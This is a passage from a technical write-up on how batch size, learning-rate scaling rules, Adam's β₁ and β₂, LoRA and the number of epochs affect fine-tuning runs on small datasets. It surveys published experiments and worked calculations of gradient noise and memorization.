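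Runs matched by the square-root rule have different summed learning rates. With a constant learning rate, the sum in this example falls from 0.019 at a batch size of 8 to 0.0068 at 64. The smaller sum can produce the same drift because steps on larger batches point in more similar directions.

When signal dominates the gradient, the distance Adam moves the weights falls in proportion to the number of steps. Square-root scaling therefore raises the learning rate too little to preserve that distance, and Adam needs linear scaling. Weights between the signal-dominated and noise-dominated cases need a scaling between the two rules.

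The rule has no term for AdamW's weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best decay in pretraining grows in proportion to batch size when the model and dataset stay the same. The omission matters little in a short fine-tuning run, where decay barely changes the weights.

### What the theorem guarantees

Malladi and colleagues prove their rule with a stochastic differential equation, which describes training as a continuous path with a drift and random jitter. A larger batch changes the equation, and the rule's new settings restore the original one. Two runs that stay close to the same equation must stay close to each other.

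To say how close, they use test functions, each of which turns the state of training into a single number, such as the size of the gradient. Write h for a test function, x for the state of the run with batch size B, and x′ for the state of the run with batch size κB. The theorem bounds the difference between their averages:

|average of h(xₖ) − average of h(x′ₖ/κ)| ≤ C(1 + κ)η²

Step k of the first run corresponds to step k/κ of the second, when both have processed the same number of examples. The bound applies to averages over the random choice of batches, so two individual runs can still end with different weights, just as two runs with different random seeds can.

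The bound loosens as κ grows, and is 6.6 times larger for a 32-fold increase in batch size than for a fourfold one. The constant C does not depend on the learning rate, but nobody knows its value for a real model, so researchers cannot use the theorem to predict whether two particular runs will agree to within 1%.

The rule also rests on several assumptions. Noise must dominate the batch gradients, and Malladi and colleagues show that no approximation of this kind can exist when the noise is much smaller than the average gradient. The loss must be smooth, and the noise cannot be too skewed or produce extreme values too often. For Adam, the proof covers only the steps after a warm-start phase, because Adam's corrections for starting its averages at zero change quickly in the first steps. It also assumes that both runs have reached the same state by the end of that phase. Malladi and colleagues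 say that the rule works in practice without such a phase, but their evidence comes from long runs. A run of 24 steps consists largely of the early steps that the proof does not cover.

The theorem covers only test functions that are smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial in the weights. Test accuracy is not smooth, since it jumps whenever an answer changes from wrong to right. The Princeton post acknowledges that accuracy and truthfulness may not meet the theorem's conditions and relies on experiments for them. A harmfulness rate has the same problem because it depends on a judge's verdict on each answer.

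### How well the rule reproduced runs

In one group of experiments, Malladi and colleagues tested the equation itself by multiplying the gradient noise by a factor ℓ, dividing the learning rate by ℓ and adjusting the other settings to match. If the equation describes training well, the results should not depend on ℓ. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the gradient size, noise size and accuracy stayed close to the original run for values of ℓ up to 8. This is good evidence that the equation fits that network, although the simulation takes ℓ² steps for each original step, so repeating it on large models takes a lot of compute.

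They then tested the rule by training two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds at batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Accuracy at the smallest and largest batch sizes differed by at most 3%. Applying the whole rule over this 32-fold range requires β₁ to be at least 0.97 at the smallest batch size, so these runs did not use the usual 0.9.

The larger experiments trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the language model RoBERTa-large on Wikipedia and books, and a 12-layer GPT model on Wikipedia articles. Small-batch and large-batch runs differed by at most 1.5% in image accuracy and 0.5 in language-model perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so at a perplexity of 20, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.025.

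These results support the claim that the rule roughly reproduces a run, at least in training from scratch on large datasets. According to the Princeton post, the rule also preserved performance after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but that comparison was between models pretrained with different batch sizes. It does not show what happens when the fine-tuning batch size changes.

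### Which learning rate gives the lowest loss?

Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million active parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, searching over the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ at each size instead of assuming a scaling rule. The best learning rate rose only about threefold from a batch size of 1 to 1,024, whereas the square-root rule implies a 32-fold increase.

That threefold figure is less precise than it looks, because at a batch size of 1 almost any learning rate Marek and colleagues tried gave nearly the lowest loss. At large batch sizes, the loss was much more sensitive to the learning rate. They suggest that a large-batch run has to take long steps to make up for taking few of them, and that the gradient predicts the loss poorly far from the current weights.

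#### Holding Adam's memory fixed in tokens

Their own recommendation concerns β₂, which controls how quickly Adam forgets old squared gradients. They define its half-life as the number of training tokens after which a gradient's contribution has halved, and hold this number fixed. When the batch size changes from B to B*, the new value is

β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

With β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient's contribution to the second-moment average halves in about 13.5 steps, or 216 examples at a batch size of 16. To keep the half-life at 216 examples with a batch size of 1, β₂ has to rise to 0.95^(1/16), or about 0.997.

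When β₂ is close to 1, the half-life rule adjusts it almost exactly as Malladi and colleagues do. For β₂ = 0.999 and a batch 16 times larger, both formulas give 0.984. The results differ more when β₂ is lower. Starting from 0.95, the same increase in batch size gives 0.44 under the half-life rule and 0.2 under Malladi and colleagues' rule, which can even produce negative values for larger increases. The two groups disagree more clearly about β₁, which Marek and colleagues would leave at 0.9 because that value worked well at every batch size they tried.

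Keeping β₂ fixed can make small batches look worse than they are. In an earlier experiment with β₂ fixed at 0.95, batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated it with the half-life held constant, the small batches did just as well. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 1 without further tuning, and it beat a standard run at 512. They turned off weight decay in the small-batch run, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the half-life rule, but the rule did work better than a fixed β₂ at the same batch size.

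For fine-tuning, they trained Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, for five epochs on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They compared a batch size of 16 with β₂ = 0.95 to a batch size of 1 with β₂ = 0.997, trying eight learning rates for each optimizer. Adam worked at a batch size of 1 without the gradient accumulation that 16 had required, and they conclude that well-tuned small batches match or beat large ones in fine-tuning too. Because they tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and changed β₂ as well, the test shows that small batches can work but provides little evidence about how much to change the learning rate.

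#### Other pretraining sweeps

Other searches found that the best learning rate rises more steeply with batch size. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, a 2026 paper on training language models with Adam, reports best rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 at batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) and *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) fit power laws for other optimizers. In the table, an exponent of x means that the best learning rate is proportional to the batch size raised to the power x, so the square-root rule has an exponent of 0.5.

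| Source | Optimizer | Exponent | Increase in rate for a batch four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | Adam | about 0.16 | 1.2 times |
| Square-root rule | Adam | 0.5 | 2 times |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | Other | 0.56 | 2.2 times |
| *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* | Other | 0.62 | 2.4 times |
| *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) | Adam | about 0.83 | 3.2 times |

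The two Adam exponents are rough estimates from the endpoints of each range. The steeper one depends on learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart, so moving one optimum to the neighbouring value would change it a lot. It also depends on the length of training, since the best rate at a batch size of 32 fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. β₂ stayed at 0.95 throughout, so small batches may have needed lower learning rates than they would with a longer half-life. That would explain some of the difference from Marek and colleagues.

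*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) describes another team's language model experiments, in which the best learning rate grew roughly with the square root of the batch size, both for AdamW and for Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Square-root scaling is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for pretraining, but the evidence does not support a single exponent.

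The exponent probably also changes with batch size. Once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, adding examples no longer justifies a longer step, because the curvature of the loss limits the useful step length. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats the square root as a local approximation, with an exponent that falls towards zero as the batch grows. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that Adam's best learning rate even starts to fall once the batch size passes the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much gradients vary between examples.

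The goals of reproducing a small-batch run and reaching the lowest loss conflict most when batches are large and their gradients accurate. Moving the model as a small-batch run would then requires raising the learning rate in proportion to batch size, while the rate that gives the lowest loss levels off or falls. To test whether batch size itself affects how often a model refuses harmful requests, a researcher needs runs that otherwise match. Tuning the learning rate for the lowest loss at each batch size doesn't ensure this, because the tuned runs may move the model by different amounts.

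### What fine-tuning sweeps have found

Fine-tuning sweeps show that the best learning rate depends less on batch size than the square-root rule implies. *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, from Thinking Machines Lab's documentation for its fine-tuning service Tinker, recommends raising the learning rate in proportion to √B at small batch sizes but warns that this "doesn't always hold" for language model fine-tuning. Its learning-rate formula has no batch-size term, yet the company reports that the formula came within 0.5% of the lowest loss from exhaustive searches, across tests that varied batch size among other settings.

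On the same page, the company suggests a batch size of about 128 and at least 100 steps, and says that 1,000 or more steps usually work best. At that batch size, 100 steps use 12,800 examples, counting repeats. The company stresses that it is not confident in its batch-size advice.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The three work for Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers. They used four customer datasets and nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. The LoRA runs used batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64, which take 625, 313, 157 and 79 steps if training includes the incomplete final batch.

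A LoRA learning rate of 10⁻³ was close to the best in almost every case. Between batch sizes of 8 and 64, the best rate rose by about 17% per doubling of the batch size in the smaller Qwen models and did not rise in Llama. The square-root rule implies a 41% rise per doubling.

Adjacent learning rates in this sweep differed by about a factor of three, so even a perfect square-root trend would have moved the optimum by only one grid step. Averaging over many models and datasets helps, but the 17% figure is still approximate. In a separate sweep on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10⁻³ was the best rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size, which makes the pattern more convincing.

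Instability may explain part of the result. Every run that failed to improve on the original model, and every run whose loss rose materially by the end, used the next rate on the grid, 3 × 10⁻³. If 10⁻³ is already near the highest stable rate, a larger batch can't use a much higher one, even when it takes too few steps. The smaller batches still reached lower losses in one epoch, so keeping the learning rate constant did not make the runs equivalent.

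#### When too few steps distort the learning rate

A high learning rate can do best in a sweep partly because the runs have too few optimizer steps. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian-first language models, reports a search for a fine-tuning learning rate at a batch size of 256. The best value was the highest one tried, equal to the peak rate from pretraining. A later comparison of seven batch sizes found that 256 was the worst, and the paper concludes that the high rate had partly compensated for too few updates. The final training still used that rate at a batch size of 64, where the square-root rule would have halved it. That training took 5,333 steps, so the high rate was applied over many more updates than in the search.

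In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) separated the number of steps from the batch size more directly. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples for one epoch, and tuned the learning rate for each of nine batch sizes. The best rate rose with batch size and then fell, as Li and colleagues had predicted for Adam, though this curve comes from a single random seed. Even with a tuned learning rate, batch size changed accuracy by more than 10%.

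Lee and Lee then gave every batch size 200 steps. Accuracy now rose with batch size up to a point, partly because the model trained on more examples, and then stopped improving. They conclude that too few updates cause part of the harm from large batches in a one-epoch run. Raising the learning rate evidently cannot make up for all the missing steps.

Batch size even changed which method appeared to be best. PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA whose developers had each reported an advantage. In Lee and Lee's comparison, PiSSA did best at large batch sizes and MiLoRA at small ones, in line with the batch sizes in their original papers. Ordinary LoRA had the highest accuracy of the three when each method used its best batch size.

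All these sweeps select for final loss or accuracy. They are good evidence against assuming that square-root scaling gives the best learning rate in fine-tuning, but they do not test whether it reproduces a fine-tuning run at a different batch size. Testing that would require comparing how the model's weights or behaviour changed at different batch sizes under the rule.

### Why large batches can hurt LoRA more

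A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning at a given batch size may not suit LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared the two methods on 10,000 reasoning examples, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes, but LoRA's loss rose faster as the batch grew. The gap between them was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but it persisted at large batch sizes.

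Making the added matrices larger did not close the gap, so a lack of capacity does not seem to be the cause. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab suspect that training a product of two matrices is harder than training the full matrix. They saw the problem only in some settings, and it may not matter much in practice if people use small batches. But someone who compares LoRA with full fine-tuning only at a large batch size could blame LoRA for a difference that would nearly disappear at a smaller one.

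Lee and Lee found that LoRA accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and they dispute the broader advice that smaller batches are always better. Dataset size may explain why the results differ. Lee and Lee varied it from 25,000 to 200,000 examples and found that larger datasets tolerated larger batches, which fits the preference for small batches in the studies with 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

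LoRA's best learning rate also depends on the number of steps for a reason unrelated to gradient noise. One of its two matrices usually starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect on the model at first. As the matrix that started at zero moves away from it, the same learning rate has a larger effect. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab therefore expect short runs to need a higher rate. They estimate that LoRA's best learning rate is about 10 times that of full fine-tuning in long runs and about 15 times in runs of under roughly 100 steps, though they call the evidence for the second figure anecdotal. Three epochs on 1,000 examples take 375 steps at a batch size of 8 and 48 at 64, so increasing only the batch size can turn a long LoRA run into a short one.

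## Do the scaling rules hold on tens to thousands of examples?

The square-root rule for Adam's learning rate comes from a theory that suits long runs on large datasets. It assumes that noise dominates every batch gradient, that successive batches are independent, and that Adam's moving averages have had time to settle. The first two assumptions are often reasonable with thousands of examples and small batches, but with a hundred examples they fail once a batch covers much of the dataset. A run of fifty steps is also too short for the averages to settle at Adam's default settings.

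### Noise in a small dataset

The linear-loss model assumes independently drawn examples, which give a batch gradient a noise variance of s²/B, where s is the standard deviation of one weight's gradient across examples. With shuffled data, no example appears twice in a batch, and the variance is

σ² = (s²/B) × (N − B)/(N − 1)

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give an equivalent correction in a footnote, but assume for simplicity that the batch is much smaller than the dataset. The table shows how much difference the correction makes.

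| N | B | Factor (N − B)/(N − 1) | Noise σ | σ with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.67s | 0.71s |
| 10 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.33s | 0.45s |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.32s |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.30s | 0.32s |
| 100 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.10s | 0.14s |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.10s |

A batch that contains the whole dataset has no sampling noise, because every such batch is the same. For smaller batches, correcting for the finite size of the dataset lowers σ only slightly, by about 5% when a batch holds a tenth of the dataset and by less than 1% when it holds 64 of 5,000 examples.

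Shuffling also breaks the independence assumption, because the noise of the batches in a complete epoch sums to zero. With ten equal batches per epoch, the noise in any two has a correlation of −1/9. With two batches the correlation is −1, so the noise in the second is the exact opposite of the noise in the first. Malladi and colleagues avoided both effects in their image-classification experiments by drawing batches with replacement.

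They also measured whether noise dominated while they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. It did for small batches, but for large batches it did so only towards the end of training. A fine-tuning run of a few large-batch steps might end before noise dominates.

#### What this does to the learning rate

In the linear-loss model, each step moves a weight by an average of ηḡ/√(ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ is the mean gradient over the dataset. The number of steps falls in proportion to 1/B, so keeping the total drift constant requires

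η ∝ B × √(ḡ² + σ²)

Linear and square-root scaling are the two extremes of this formula. In a small dataset, which one is closer depends on how ḡ compares with what chance alone would produce. Even if the examples' gradients had no direction in common, their average would typically have size s/√N, or about 0.1s for 100 examples and 0.3s for 10.

For a weight at this chance level, the formula gives the square-root rule at every batch size up to N. If the examples share a real direction, ḡ is larger and the matching learning rate grows more nearly in proportion to B. With 10 examples and ḡ = s, for instance, raising the batch size from 1 to 10 multiplies the matching learning rate by 7.1, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule and 10 under the linear rule. Linear scaling therefore requires both that the noise vanish and that the examples agree. These results are calculations, and Malladi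 and colleagues' experiments do not test them because their datasets were far larger.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues proposed a single number for how much the examples disagree, the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, it is

B_noise = (sum of s² over all weights) / (sum of ḡ² over all weights)

For one weight this is (s/ḡ)², the crossover batch size in the linear-loss model.

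The noise scale comes from asking which learning rate lowers the loss most in one step of stochastic gradient descent. A longer step gains in proportion to η but loses in proportion to η², because the loss surface curves. Noise increases the loss term without increasing the gain, and its contribution shrinks as 1/B. The best learning rate is therefore

η(B) = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Progress per step falls by the same factor, so a batch size equal to the noise scale gives half the progress of a noiseless step. The simple form of the noise scale assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, while the exact form weights both sums by curvature.

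McCandlish and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes far below the noise scale make similar progress after the same number of training examples, while runs with batch sizes far above it make similar progress after the same number of optimizer steps. So if a small dataset has a low noise scale, two large-batch runs with the same number of epochs may progress very differently unless they also take the same number of steps.

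For Adam, they used a modified formula to choose where to start their learning-rate searches:

η(B) = η* / (1 + B*/B)^α

Here η* and B* are constants for each task, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. If B* were 50, raising the batch size from 10 to 100 would double the best learning rate with α = 0.5 and quadruple it with α = 1. The exponent is 0.5 if Adam's denominator tracks the current noise. With β₂ = 0.999 the denominator may react too slowly, which pushes α towards 1. This argument for a higher α is weaker for a new run, because Adam's start-up correction makes the denominator reflect the chosen batch size from the first step.

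#### Measurements

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale early in training was about 50 images for handwritten digits, 400 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 tokens (50 sequences of 20 tokens) for a language model. Averaged over training, it was 900 images, 2,000 images and 150,000 tokens. The noise scale grows as the mean gradient shrinks.

Fine-tuning could have a high noise scale because a pretrained model already has a low loss on ordinary text, and a low loss usually goes with a high noise scale. But a hundred examples in the same format or tone may have very similar gradients, which would lower the noise scale.

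Published measurements do not settle the question. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released noise-scale data from 433 training runs on images and text, but none of the runs fine-tuned a language model. They found that one model's measured noise scale changed almost tenfold when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16, so a noise scale means little unless the learning rate is also known.

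The usual way to estimate the noise scale is to compare the average squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes. If it is 51 for single examples and 1.78 for batches of 64, the squared length of the mean gradient is 1 and the summed variance is 50, so the noise scale is 50/1 = 50. Separating the mean gradient from the variance takes a lot of data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) used batch sizes of 1 and 64 and averaged over 4,096 batches of unseen text.

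A researcher with only 100 examples can compute all 100 gradients and obtain the exact noise scale of that dataset. At the start of training it should not be much above 100, because random variation among N examples is enough to give the mean gradient a squared length of about 1/N of the summed variance. If fresh examples of the same kind had a noise scale of 1,000, a sample of 100 of them would have a noise scale of about 91. A full batch is therefore roughly at or above the noise scale at this stage. This limit no longer applies once the model begins to fit the examples, because the mean gradient can then shrink towards zero while individual gradients stay large.

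### Adam's best learning rate can fall as batches grow

In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the best learning rate levels off at large batch sizes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, derived a curve for Adam that rises and then falls:

η(B) = 2η_max / (√(B_noise/B) + √(B/B_noise))

The best learning rate peaks at batch size B = B_noise, which has a different formula here but the same interpretation. The best rate is 80% of its peak at a quarter of that batch size or four times it, and 47% at sixteen times.

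The derivation replaces Adam's update with the sign of each weight's gradient, which is exact for the first step of a run. With a small batch, many signs are wrong and the moves of different weights partly cancel. With a larger batch, more signs are right and the weights move together more consistently. The gain from a step grows in proportion to this consistency, but the penalty from curvature grows with its square, because it depends on pairs of weights moving together. Beyond the peak in the best learning rate, a shorter step is therefore better. At very large batch sizes, the signs stop changing and the best rate settles at a constant.

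Their experiment closest to small-data fine-tuning trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on 10,500 questions and answers, with batch sizes from 4 to 114 and 30 random seeds for each setting. After each run reached a target loss, they looked for the learning rate that lowered the loss most over the next 50 steps. The results fit their curve, but the older formula with α = 0.5 also fit well, so this experiment is weak evidence that the best learning rate eventually falls as batch size grows.

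Pretraining experiments more clearly support the idea that the best learning rate rises and then falls as batch size B grows. In *Time Transfer*, Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (2024) found that the best rate rose roughly as √B and then fell roughly as 1/√B, with the peak moving to larger batches as training continued. Aach and colleagues saw the peak at batches of about 0.5 to 1 million tokens, close to the noise scale at the end of training.

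The closest evidence from fine-tuning is the rise and fall that Lee and Lee saw with LoRA on 100,000 examples, using a single seed. If the peak also moves with training length in fine-tuning, a short run on similar examples could pass it at quite a small batch size, but this is still a prediction.

### Adam's averages in a short run

Marek and colleagues measure the half-life in tokens. Its length in steps is the number n for which βⁿ = ½. The table also gives Adam's start-up correction factor after t steps, 1 − βᵗ, which approaches 100% as t grows.

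| Setting | Half-life in steps | 1 − βᵗ after 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 0.9 | 6.6 | 41% | 99% |
| β₂ = 0.95 | 13.5 | 23% | 92% |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 693 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The theorem behind the square-root rule excludes a start-up phase of unspecified length. With β₂ = 0.999, a 50-step run may never leave that phase. With β₂ = 0.95, the moving averages have mostly settled by step 50, but not by step 5.

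Adam still works during start-up, but with β₂ = 0.999 its denominator weights all the squared gradients so far almost equally. At step 50, the first squared gradient still has 95% of the weight of the latest one, compared with only 8% when β₂ = 0.95. If a parameter's gradient drops to a tenth of its size after step 25, its update at step 50 is about 0.23η with β₂ = 0.999 and 0.34η with β₂ = 0.95. Two short runs with the same data, batch size and learning rate can therefore move a parameter different distances if they use different values of β₂.

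For a batch ten times larger, the full rule lowers β₂ from 0.999 to 0.99. The correction factor after 5 steps is 4.9%, the same as after 50 steps in the original run, so the two runs stay at the same stage of start-up. But the rule also lowers β₁ from 0.9 to 0, its lowest usable value, which removes the averaging of gradients. Malladi and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by starting from β₁ = 0.999, in a run of 97,500 steps. In a 50-step run, that value would give all past gradients almost equal weight.

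### Fifty steps or five

Training on 100 examples for five epochs takes 50 steps at a batch size of 10 and 5 steps at a batch size of 100. With a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the small-batch run's learning rate summed over all steps is 2.5 × 10⁻³. The three obvious choices for the large-batch run each preserve a different quantity.

| Choice at B = 100 | Learning rate | Summed learning rate | Same as in the 50-step run |
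|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Approximate limit on a single step |
| Square-root | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Drift of weights with a mean gradient at the chance level |
| Linear | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | Approximate limit on total movement, and nearly the drift of signal-dominated weights |

None of these choices matches every weight. The full batch has no sampling noise, so with a constant gradient each of its five steps moves every weight by about η, however small the weight's mean gradient. At a batch size of 10, the drift depends on how much the examples agree:

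| Mean gradient ḡ | Drift over 50 steps at B = 10 | Rate at B = 100 that gives the same drift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03s | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 times |
| 0.1s | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 times |
| 0.3s | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 times |
| 1s | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 times |

The full-batch run moves a weight just as far when the examples' gradients for it barely agree as when they agree strongly. Changing the learning rate scales all movements by the same factor, so it can't restore the proportions of the small-batch run. To match the two runs, a researcher has to choose a quantity to match, such as the total distance moved or the movement of the weights whose gradients agree most.

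Both tables come from the linear-loss model, which assumes a constant gradient. That assumption is least plausible for the linear choice, where one step is as long as ten steps of the original run. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was near 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 5,000 examples, so 5 × 10⁻⁴ could well be unstable.

Tuning the learning rate for the lowest loss would not make the runs equal either. Suppose the dataset's noise scale is 50. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, corrected for a finite dataset, 50 steps at a batch size of 10 and the best learning rate make about as much progress as 9 noiseless steps. The full-batch run takes only 5 noiseless steps. The formula is for stochastic gradient descent, but Li and colleagues derive one of the same form for Adam.

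In fine-tuning experiments on larger datasets, tuning the learning rate also compensates for a larger batch size only up to a point. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned the learning rate for LoRA at each batch size while training a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. The best accuracy was about 20% at batch sizes up to 128 and declined from 256 onwards.

Direct comparisons of square-root and linear scaling come from much longer runs. Malladi and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam on CIFAR-10 and found that a linear rule that also rescaled β₁ and β₂ reached about the same final accuracy as the square-root rule. But the square-root rule followed the small-batch run more closely during training. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the linear rule lowered accuracy substantially. These results support the square-root rule where noise dominates, but they are weak evidence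 about a five-step run on full batches.

For datasets of a few thousand examples, O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules is more informative. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA for about 157 to 625 steps, using either a constant learning rate or cosine decay. If the decay ends near zero, the learning rates summed over all steps are about twice as large with the constant schedule. At 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule gave a lower loss in all six comparisons, which suggests that the decayed runs had not moved the weights far enough. At 10⁻³, the best rate in their main experiments, the constant schedule gave a higher loss in all six, although the lack of small final steps may explain part of that.

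## What does training for more epochs do?

Training for more epochs adds optimizer steps and repeats examples the model has already seen. Extra steps can move the weights further even on new data, while repetition lets the model memorize individual examples. Most fine-tuning experiments change both at once, so a difference in results between one epoch and three could come from either or both.

### Separating repetition from added steps

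At a batch size of 10, one epoch on 100 examples takes 10 steps. A researcher who wants 50 steps can repeat the same examples or collect new ones.

| Training run | Steps | Times the model sees each example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 1 epoch | 10 | 1 |
| 100 examples, 5 epochs | 50 | 5 |
| 500 examples, 1 epoch | 50 | 1 |

At the same batch size, five epochs on 100 examples take as many steps as one epoch on 500, so any difference between those runs comes from repeating examples instead of using new ones. Comparing one epoch with five on the same 100 examples cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of taking more steps.

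In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison over a wide range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on long step-by-step solutions, using a batch size of 1. Every run started from the original model and had its own learning-rate schedule. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Olmo3-7B, after training on mathematics solutions, averaged over two sets of competition mathematics problems and a graduate-level science test.

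| Examples | Epochs | Steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |

Training for four epochs instead of one on 6,400 examples raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Taking the same number of extra steps on new examples raised it by only 2.7 points, so most of the gain came from repetition. The comparison probably isn't biased towards repetition, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate in one-epoch runs on 51,200 examples.

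Part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. On a more general dataset, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, but they do not establish what causes the repetition advantage. Their runs took thousands of steps on long reasoning examples, so the advantage may not carry over to a 50-step run that teaches a short, simple behaviour.

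### How repetition leads to memorization

Training loss can fall because the model learns what the examples have in common, which also helps on new examples of the same kind, or because it learns the particular wording of each example, which doesn't. A simple calculation shows how large each effect is.

Suppose that the gradients stay constant during one epoch of stochastic gradient descent. Write G² for the squared length of the mean gradient and V for the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all weights. A step lowers the loss on an example by η times the dot product of the batch gradient and that example's own gradient. For two different examples the dot product averages G², and for an example with itself it averages G² + V. Adding up the steps of the epoch gives

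fall in loss on a training example = (η/B) × (N G² + V)

fall in loss on a new example = (η/B) × N G²

The extra term V is the start of memorization. It doesn't grow with the dataset, because each example contributes to only one step per epoch, but the shared term grows with N. Memorization therefore accounts for more of the fall in loss when the dataset is small. If the gradient noise scale, V/G², is 50, the loss on a training example falls 6 times as much as the loss on a new one when N = 10, 1.5 times as much when N = 100, and 1.01 times as much when N = 5,000.

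Each additional epoch adds another V term. The shared term shrinks as the model learns the common pattern, so later epochs increasingly lower the loss by fitting details of individual examples.

Kopiczko and colleagues used Adam, but their measurements are consistent with this. They recorded how often the model's top prediction for the next token matched the training text. With 51,200 total steps in each run, the match rate for Olmo3-7B was 76% after one epoch, 84% after 4, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. The rate depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on dataset size, as the V term implies. Training loss approached zero while held-out loss rose, which normally indicates overfitting, yet benchmark accuracy kept improving until the model had memorized nearly all the training text.

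Beyond that point, more repetition helped little and sometimes hurt. Olmo3-7B stayed at about 39% from 16 to 128 epochs. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128. All these runs took the same number of steps, so the decline came from training on fewer distinct examples.

The weights can keep changing after the model has memorized the training data. Gradients shrink as the model's predictions approach certainty, but Adam's steps can stay large if the small remaining gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

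Repeating examples does not always damage a model's other abilities more than training on new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B either for many epochs on 200 examples or for one epoch on a larger dataset, with the same number of steps. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less with repetition than with the larger dataset.

### Too few steps in the BERT studies of 2020

Researchers commonly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for three epochs on classification tasks. On small datasets, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs failed altogether. The usual explanation was the lack of data.

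*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) tested that explanation directly. The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and fine-tuned BERT on them with 25 random seeds. The results varied more than with the full datasets. But when they trained on the 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, the variation fell almost to the full-dataset level. They concluded that the small number of steps had caused the instability, partly by changing the learning-rate schedule, and that dataset size itself had not.

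*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also concludes that three epochs are too few for some small datasets and that longer training can stabilize the results. However, it attributes most failed runs to the version of Adam used for BERT, which left out the correction for starting both moving averages at zero.

With Adam's default settings and a constant gradient, omitting bias correction makes the first step 3.2 times the learning rate, the twelfth 6.6 times and the fiftieth 4.5 times. Every step in a fifty-step run would be too large unless learning-rate warm-up offset the effect. A longer run would have time to recover, which may be one reason why extra epochs helped. Small-data BERT runs could therefore suffer from both too few steps and steps that were too large.

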